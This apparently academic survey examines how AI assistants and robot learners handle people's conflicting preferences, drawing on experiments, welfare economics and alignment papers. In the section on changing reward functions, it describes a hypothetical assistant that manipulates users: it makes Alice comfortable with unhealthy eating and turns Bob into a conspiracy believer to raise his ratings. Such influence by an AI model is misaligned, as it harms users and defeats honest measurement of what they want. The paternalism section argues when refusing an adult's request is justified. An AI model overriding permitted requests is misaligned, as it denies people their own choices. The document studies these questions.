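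Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, asked 596 Cornell students to make the same hypothetical retirement investment choices in up to seven formats. They then showed students pairs of their own conflicting choices and asked whether it made sense for the two to differ. Students who thought the choices should match could pick which one to keep, change both or change neither. The 237 students who came back for a second session two to four weeks later revised 46.0% of their conflicting pairs, but only 1.9% of the pairs they were shown that already agreed.

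Over the two sessions, students' inconsistencies fell from 22.4% to 8.4% of those possible, and their circular preferences (such as A over B, B over C and C over A) fell from 38.1% to 5.3%. However, students chose differently about 14% of the time depending on whether they had previously turned down a safe investment, and this did not decline after they reconsidered. When students left a conflict in place, their most common reason (57%) was that the two situations were different enough to justify different choices.

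A driver might say the same about driving and riding. The learner would then have no conflict to resolve, but it would need separate reward functions for driving and riding.

In *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022), Nielsen and Rehbeck asked 110 people which general rules they wanted their choices to follow, then had them choose between gambles for real money. One rule was that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should take A over C. People adopted such rules about 85% of the time. When they were shown that their choices broke a rule they had adopted and could revise either one, they changed the choices in 47% of cases, dropped the rule in 13% and left the contradiction alone in 37%. A learner that relies on the person to settle every conflict will therefore sometimes get no answer.

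### A robot that names what it is unsure about

A robot can also ask for a better demonstration. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) observe that people who attend to a feature keep it fairly constant. If someone always holds a cup upright but carries it past a laptop at widely varying distances, they may not care about the laptop, or they may have been too busy with the cup to think about it. Their robot compares how much each feature varies to the variation expected from people who attend to it and from people who don't. It then tells the person which feature it is unsure how to handle, such as distance to the laptop, and asks for new demonstrations.

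The robot also changes how it interprets the demonstrations by giving each feature its own β. In the new demonstrations, β is high for the named feature and low for the others. This is reversed in the original demonstrations.

Twelve people guided a real robot arm as it carried a mug. Before giving new demonstrations, they heard an explanation, watched the robot perform what it had learned so far, or got no guidance. Everyone tried all three. The researchers measured how much the new demonstrations improved the learned reward, on a scale where 1 is the whole range between the best and worst trajectories:

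| Before the new demonstrations | Average change |
|---|---|
| Explanation | +0.021 |
| Watching the robot | −0.016 |
| No guidance | −0.018 |

The improvement is only about 2% of the range, and much of it came from how the robot weighted the demonstrations. Without the special weighting, the explained demonstrations made the reward worse too (−0.017). When all three conditions used the weighting, the differences between them were no longer significant. But the explanation justifies the weighting, because without it there is no reason to assume that the person was attending to the laptop. People who had only watched the robot often misjudged which feature it had failed to learn.

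Explanations did not make teaching feel significantly easier, and people liked them no better than watching the robot. The researchers also made sure the explanation always named the right feature, so the experiment doesn't test whether the robot can identify that feature with real people.

This method addresses inattention, which is only one cause of conflict. In the version of the laptop example where the arm is very hard to move, the person takes the direct path over the laptop more than 99% of the time. Their distance from the laptop hardly varies, so the robot would infer that they had attended to it and would not ask about it. Asking would not help anyway, because the person already knows about the laptop and the arm would still be just as hard to move. Comparisons would reveal the problem, and Merker and colleagues suggest adding them in future work.

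### Is the revised answer more authentic?

Benjamin and colleagues assume that reconsidered choices are closer to what a person would want after full deliberation and without errors. Some evidence supports this: agreement between students' answers in the two sessions rose from 68.1% for first answers to 72.2% for final ones. If students were only tidying up their answers, they might have settled on different choices in each session. The increase was real but not large, and more than a quarter of the final answers still differed between sessions.

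For 46% of revisions, the students said that their first choice had been a mistake, so they seem to have corrected an error. For another 38%, they said that answering all the questions had changed what they wanted. In those cases, they may have thought harder about an existing preference, or the experiment may have led them to form a new one, as we'd expect if people construct preferences when asked.

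The students may also have been trying to please the researchers. When their answers conflicted, students read that they had chosen one option in one question "but" the other in another, and Benjamin and colleagues concede that this word hints at an error. The screens for matching answers contained no such hint. Students rarely changed those answers, which shows that people don't revise just because someone asks, but they might still revise if someone suggests that they have contradicted themselves.

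Nielsen and Rehbeck tried to measure this kind of pressure by including deliberately absurd rules, each the opposite of a sensible one. People adopted the absurd rules only about 11% of the time, and when their choices broke one, they usually didn't change the choices to fit it. A follow-up with 500 people online used a single, more complicated rule and its opposite. But there, people who had adopted a rule and broken it changed their choices to fit it 31% of the time, whether the rule was the sensible one or the absurd one. At least in that group, revising a choice is poor evidence that someone had discovered what they really wanted.

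A different way of asking can reverse the main conclusion. In *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) left out the absurd rules, which may have made the sensible ones look better than they are. They also displayed the gambles so that people could see what they might regret, and let people reconsider all their choices under a rule together, including those that already followed it. Of the violations the researchers could classify clearly, about 70% were intentional, meaning that people kept their choices and finally rejected the rule, and about 30% were mistakes. The wording of the questions can't account for the whole difference between the two experiments, because the researchers also picked gambles that gave people a reason to break the rules and counted people who had never adopted a rule. Still, a designer's estimate of how often people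 want their contradictions fixed would depend heavily on which experiment the designer relied on.

A learner should therefore treat a reconciled answer as one more kind of feedback, with its own possible biases, rather than as the person's true preference. It could check the answer by asking again in a different way, or by later letting the person return to their original choice, which Benjamin and colleagues recommend for future experiments. If people switch back as readily as they switched, the revision reflects how the question was asked more than what they prefer. A stronger test would be whether people later act more in line with their revised answers, but Benjamin and colleagues had no data on this.

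For Alice, the timing of the question matters as much as its wording. Even if the assistant shows her everything she has said and eaten, she will probably say she prefers the toast if asked on a quiet afternoon, and the cake if asked when it is on the table.

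## Which of a person's actions and judgments should count as what they want?

After asking Alice both on a quiet afternoon and at the table, the assistant still has to decide whether to put cake or avocado toast on her shopping list. More data can't settle this, because any record of behaviour fits many combinations of wants and biases. Economists and philosophers have argued about the same problem for decades, because doctors and governments also have to act for people who contradict themselves.

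### Letting choices decide

The simplest position is that people want what they choose. Gul and Pesendorfer defend it in *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2005). They think economists should study choices, leave mental processes to psychologists, and not try to improve people's aims. This position is attractive because it stops others from overruling Alice by claiming to know her mind better than she does.

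Kőszegi and Rabin, in *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis*, point out that judging people's well-being by their choices assumes that they are fully rational. A defender of this approach could reply that Alice's choices are consistent once we treat cake she picks at the table and cake she orders a day ahead as different things, only one of which she wants.

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, explain why this reply doesn't help anyone who has to choose for Alice. Any cake an assistant gives her is cake the assistant picked, rather than cake she picked at the table, and none of her past choices involved cake picked by the assistant. To learn anything from her choices, the assistant has to treat the cake as the same regardless of when she picks it, and then her choices do conflict.

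Bernheim and Rangel propose relying on the choices that don't conflict. Under their rule, option x beats option y if the person never chooses y when x is available. Suppose Alice never takes soup when there is cake or toast. Cake and toast then both beat soup, but neither beats the other, because she picks cake at the table and toast when choosing the day before. Bernheim and Rangel prove that this rule never ranks options in a circle, and that no other rule can rank more options without sometimes overruling a choice.

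The rule doesn't settle the case we care about, so Bernheim and Rangel allow an analyst to discard choices made by people who misunderstood their options. They give the example of American visitors to Britain who look left, step into the road and get hit by a car coming from the right. Stepping into the road isn't evidence that they wanted to be hit. Other evidence, such as a test of what the person knew, can help identify such choices.

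This doesn't help with Alice, who correctly predicts how the cake will affect her. Some people would trust her choice the day before because she is not yet tempted. Others would trust her choice at the table because they think people fully appreciate a pleasure only when it is in front of them. Bernheim and Rangel conclude that choices alone can't settle this, and would accept the ambiguity.

### Correcting what people want

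Another position is that we should give people what they *would* want if they were better informed and thought more clearly. The economist John Harsanyi counted the preferences a person would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned carefully and were in a calm state of mind. The philosopher Peter Railton asked what a fully informed version of you would want the real you to want. In 2004, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a similar idea for humanity as a whole, which he called coherent extrapolated volition. A very powerful AI would act on what people would wish if they knew more and thought faster, where those wishes agree.

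This position works well for the shopper who bought expensive peanuts because they overlooked a cheaper packet. But nobody can observe informed preferences, so a designer has to choose how to correct the observed ones. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, adds that a person who is well informed and reasons well can still want to hurt themselves or someone else.

Alice isn't missing any facts, so the only thing left to correct is the extra weight she gives to the present. Calling that an error assumes that every moment should count equally. Some philosophers think reason can judge aims as well as methods, so that it would be irrational to devote your life to counting blades of grass. Gabriel objects that these philosophers disagree about which aims are reasonable.

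Critics also worry that an idealised Alice would be too different from the real one. She might feel no temptation and so keep cake in the house. Railton's version avoids this problem because the idealised Alice advises the real one, and would probably tell her to leave the cake in the shop.

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt observed that people have desires about their own desires. An addict may want a drug and also want to be free of that craving. Frankfurt's work suggests a test that relies on Alice's actual attitudes. If she wishes she didn't want cake, her desire for toast is the one she endorses.

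But it isn't obvious why a desire about a desire should have more authority, or why we shouldn't ask whether Alice endorses that higher desire too. Frankfurt answered that a person can commit to a desire so decisively that no further question arises. Alice might still commit to health in the afternoon and to enjoying life at the table. Bernheim and Rangel raise a similar problem about letting people choose which of their choices should count. If Alice decides this before lunch, her decision is just another choice made at a distance from the cake.

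### Counting how life feels

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman distinguished the utility that explains people's choices from *experienced* utility, which is how good or bad their lives feel from moment to moment. If the 6 points of pleasure and 8 points of later harm in Alice's example both measure how she feels, the cake's experienced utility is −2 no matter when she decides. This measure gives a clear answer and can correct for people's mistakes in predicting what they will enjoy.

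Happiness is difficult to measure. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, note that when people judge their overall happiness, they give too much weight to whatever they are thinking about at the time. Reports of happiness can therefore depend on context, just as choices do. Kahneman's remedy was to ask people repeatedly how they feel in the moment, instead of asking for an overall judgment. Hartwich similarly had passengers signal discomfort on a handset during their rides.

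Better measures of well-being would still miss some of what people who care about more than their feelings want. Someone may want to write a novel even if it makes them miserable. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* treats reports of well-being only as evidence of what people would choose when we can't observe a well-informed choice.

### Is there a rational self underneath?

Many attempts to correct choices assume that people have consistent preferences underneath their errors. Infante and colleagues describe this as imagining a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. They argue that psychology gives us no reason to believe in such an agent.

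Their example is Joe, who takes cream cake or fruit depending on which the cafeteria displays more prominently. To find out what Joe really wants, we might imagine him with Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. This improved Joe knows exactly how much he would enjoy the cake and how much healthier the fruit would be. But there may be no correct way to weigh pleasure against health. If reasoning can't settle the choice, he makes no mistake by taking whichever is displayed more prominently. So even with perfect reasoning, his choices might depend on the display as much as before.

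Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plainly mistakes, such as paying more than necessary for identical electricity. That choice can be compared with an objective ranking of the options, but a choice between cake and fruit cannot.

*The Econ within or the Econ above* describes a reply from the philosopher Daniel Hausman about someone who cares about her health and knows that sugar is bad for her, but goes on sugar binges and regrets them. Hausman thinks we can say that she would choose fruit if she were rational, without supposing that a rational agent lives in her head. The article develops this into a theory in which a person's corrected preferences are the ones they would have if their attitudes fitted together.

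This is a good answer to the charge of bad psychology, but it doesn't always determine which attitude should change. The woman could also become consistent by caring less about her health. Regret makes that seem wrong for her, but Alice may regret eating the cake that evening and then regret missing it the next time she goes without.

Infante and colleagues suggest that we could instead value people's opportunities to choose, even when their choices depend on context. This approach has limits in the cafeteria, where something has to go at the front of the counter, and Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler argue that whoever arranges the food can't avoid influencing what people eat. A recommender system has the same problem, because it has to put something at the top of the page.

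### Where the positions agree

The driver who makes fast lane changes but prefers to watch cautious ones is an easier case than Alice. Bernheim and Rangel separate the features of an experience from the circumstances in which someone chooses it. Being in control is part of what driving feels like, so on their account driving fast and being driven fast are different options.

If the driver wants a calmer ride for this reason, the positions give these answers:

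| What counts | Alice's lunch | The driver's ride |
|---|---|---|
| Whatever people choose | Cake at the table, toast the day before | Calm, if the driver really gets the ride they pick |
| Choices made without clear error | No answer | Calm |
| Informed preferences | Toast, if all moments should count equally | Calm, unless they misjudge the car's skill |
| Desires the person endorses | Toast, if she wishes she didn't want cake | Calm, unless they wish they were less nervous |
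| How life feels | Toast, if the later harm outweighs the pleasure | Calm, if it feels better during the ride |
| Opportunities to choose | Let her choose each time | Let them choose each time |

The positions mostly agree that the car should drive calmly when the driver is a passenger. They also agree about many conflicts in robot teaching. For example, they all hold that a student who spills coffee because the joystick is clumsy didn't want to spill it. They disagree when someone understands their options, can carry out either one, and still wants different things at different times. None of them gives a reason to average the two signals and conclude that Alice doesn't care what she eats.

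### What should an AI system aim for?

Gabriel lists six things an AI system could follow, and finds a problem with each:

| Target | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| Instructions | The system takes them too literally, as when King Midas got his wish that everything he touched would turn to gold |
| Intentions | The person may intend something harmful or misinformed |
| Preferences shown in behaviour | People choose things that hurt them |
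| Informed preferences | Good information doesn't guarantee good aims |
| Interests or well-being | Stealing may benefit someone but still be wrong |
| Values | People disagree about values and about who should choose them |

He has two further objections to relying on behaviour. People have preferences about other people's private lives, and satisfying those could restrict someone else's freedom. People who have had few opportunities may also learn to want less than they deserve, and a system that gave them only what they chose would help to keep them in that position.

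Gabriel favours moral principles that combine several targets. For instance, a system could follow a person's directions unless doing so would harm someone else. This principle would rule out helping Alice steal a cake, but it wouldn't settle whether the system should buy her one.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, think preferences are the wrong target altogether. They argue that people construct preferences from their reasons and values, and that some values have no common scale. A single reward function hides this by giving every outcome a number. They think reward learning suits only narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade one aim off against another. Such tasks might include choosing how much space to leave between cars, but not running someone's life.

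Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose holding a general assistant to the standard of what a good assistant would do. A good human assistant would probably buy the cake if Alice asked, and might remind her of her plan to eat better. They wouldn't hide the cake, or keep offering it because they knew she would give in. This seems a sensible way to act without first discovering what Alice truly wants.

People disagree about what makes a good assistant. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone affected to negotiate the standards. Designers would still have to ask people what they think, and the answers might depend on how and when they asked. But people can debate a general standard openly and in advance, which they can't do for every individual decision, such as what to have for lunch.

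*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) suggests collecting values, which it defines as criteria people use in choosing and care about for their own sake. Alice might say that she values her health and celebrating with friends. Knowing this would help an assistant distinguish a birthday from an ordinary Tuesday, but it would help less on a Tuesday when she simply feels like cake.

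### When the system changes the person

So far, the assistant has responded to Alice's wants without affecting them. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) consider an assistant that can change what a person wants. In their example, a woman also called Alice asks her assistant to refuse all future requests for unhealthy food, but later tells it to ignore this and order fast food. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction might learn to soothe her worries about her health, so that she eats badly and feels fine about it.

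This would also remove the conflict between what she says and what she eats. A designer who measured success by how well the two matched would think the assistant had done well.

Carroll and colleagues show how ordinary training can reward such influence. In their example, Bob dislikes conspiracy theories, but exposure to them would make him a believer. He rates the first one the system shows him at −100, then becomes a believer and rates each later one at +100. If showing him nothing scores 0, the system breaks even after two rounds and is 100 points ahead after three. A system that maximizes the sum of Bob's ratings as he gives them will therefore convert him if it has enough time.

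Using only Bob's original ratings prevents this, but it can lock him into the views he started with. If he already believed in conspiracies when the system learned his reward function, it would keep showing him conspiracy content. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of defining success when preferences change. All of them either reward some undesirable influence or make the system so cautious that it often does nothing.

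They also point out that we can't tell from the numbers which influence is acceptable. The same numbers could describe someone who dislikes their first few piano lessons and comes to love playing. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) notes that schools and public health campaigns shape preferences on purpose, often with wide approval. It suggests that people should be able to endorse the changes on reflection, and that the influence should not be manipulative. Endorsement alone can't be enough, since Bob the believer would also endorse what happened to him. It would be safer to ask people beforehand which kinds of influence they accept, and not to reward the system for their later approval.

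### A change of mind or a lapse of attention?

People also change their answers without any influence from the system. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. The descriptions included medical facts, such as years of life gained, and personal ones, such as past violent crimes. The researchers analysed answers from 404 people who completed at least three sessions over up to two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons, and six scenarios appeared repeatedly within and across sessions.

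On average, people changed their answer to the same scenario 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when the choice was difficult. The researchers also fitted a model to each person's answers in each session, and a person's models agreed less the further apart the sessions were (ρ = −0.12, a weak correlation). Random errors alone shouldn't produce this pattern, so some people's way of deciding may have changed.

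Keswani and colleagues found that, among people whose repeated answers were relatively stable, decisions came to depend on fewer features over time. These people may have worked out what mattered most to them, in which case a learner should use their later answers. Or they may have become tired and stopped reading the other features, in which case it should use the earlier ones. The researchers conclude that choices alone can't distinguish these explanations, and recommend asking people for their reasons.

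The person could also try again when rested. If they went back to considering all the features, fatigue would be the better explanation. Keswani and colleagues followed people for only a couple of weeks, and the participants were not doctors and knew the patients were hypothetical. People who make real allocation decisions might be more consistent, or change their minds for better reasons.

### Paternalism and exploitation

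An assistant that refuses to buy Alice cake is paternalistic, while one that offers her cake whenever she is likely to give in exploits her weakness. Both can use the same model of Alice, and each can justify its behaviour by something she has said or done.

Infante and colleagues warn against hiding paternalism by calling every unwise choice a mistake. A parent who limits a two-year-old's chocolate openly takes responsibility for the decision and doesn't need to pretend that the child secretly wants less. Bernheim and Rangel allow something similar for adults with severe dementia, whose own choices may be too unreliable to use, and suggest looking at what comparable people with sound judgment would choose.

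Alice is a competent adult, so there is a strong case for letting her set the rules. She could tell the assistant not to buy cake unless she lifts the ban a day in advance. The delay would protect her from a sudden craving, and if she only praised toast to impress her friends, she could quietly cancel the rule. A day's notice still favours the preferences she has when the cake is far away, but she would have accepted that knowingly and could undo it.

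When someone hasn't set a rule, the right default depends on how bad each error would be. Suppose buying the cake would leave Alice 2 points worse off if her regrets are real and 2 points better off if they are for show. An assistant that considered only these outcomes should refuse if it thought the regrets were more likely than not to be real. If being overruled also leaves her 1 point worse off, it should refuse only if it is more than 75% sure the regrets are real.

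Now suppose a gambler who earlier pleaded with an assistant to keep a betting account locked asks it to unlock the account. If the plea was sincere, they lose 20 points when the account is unlocked, and if not, they gain 2. With the same loss as before for being overruled, the assistant should refuse if there is more than about a 14% chance that the plea was sincere. Someone who thinks only choices matter would reject this calculation because it scores welfare separately from choices. But on most of the other positions, the assistant should protect people more when the harm is severe and hard to undo.

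The answer should also depend on who bears the consequences. Keswani and colleagues contrast film recommendations with medical decisions, where following the wrong preference does more damage. Medical decisions can also affect other people. Alice's right to make her own mistakes is a good reason to let her choose a bad film, but that right doesn't extend to decisions about someone else's kidney. Similarly, the driver can decide how calm a ride they want, but if they prefer to cut in just ahead of other cars, the people in those cars have a say too.
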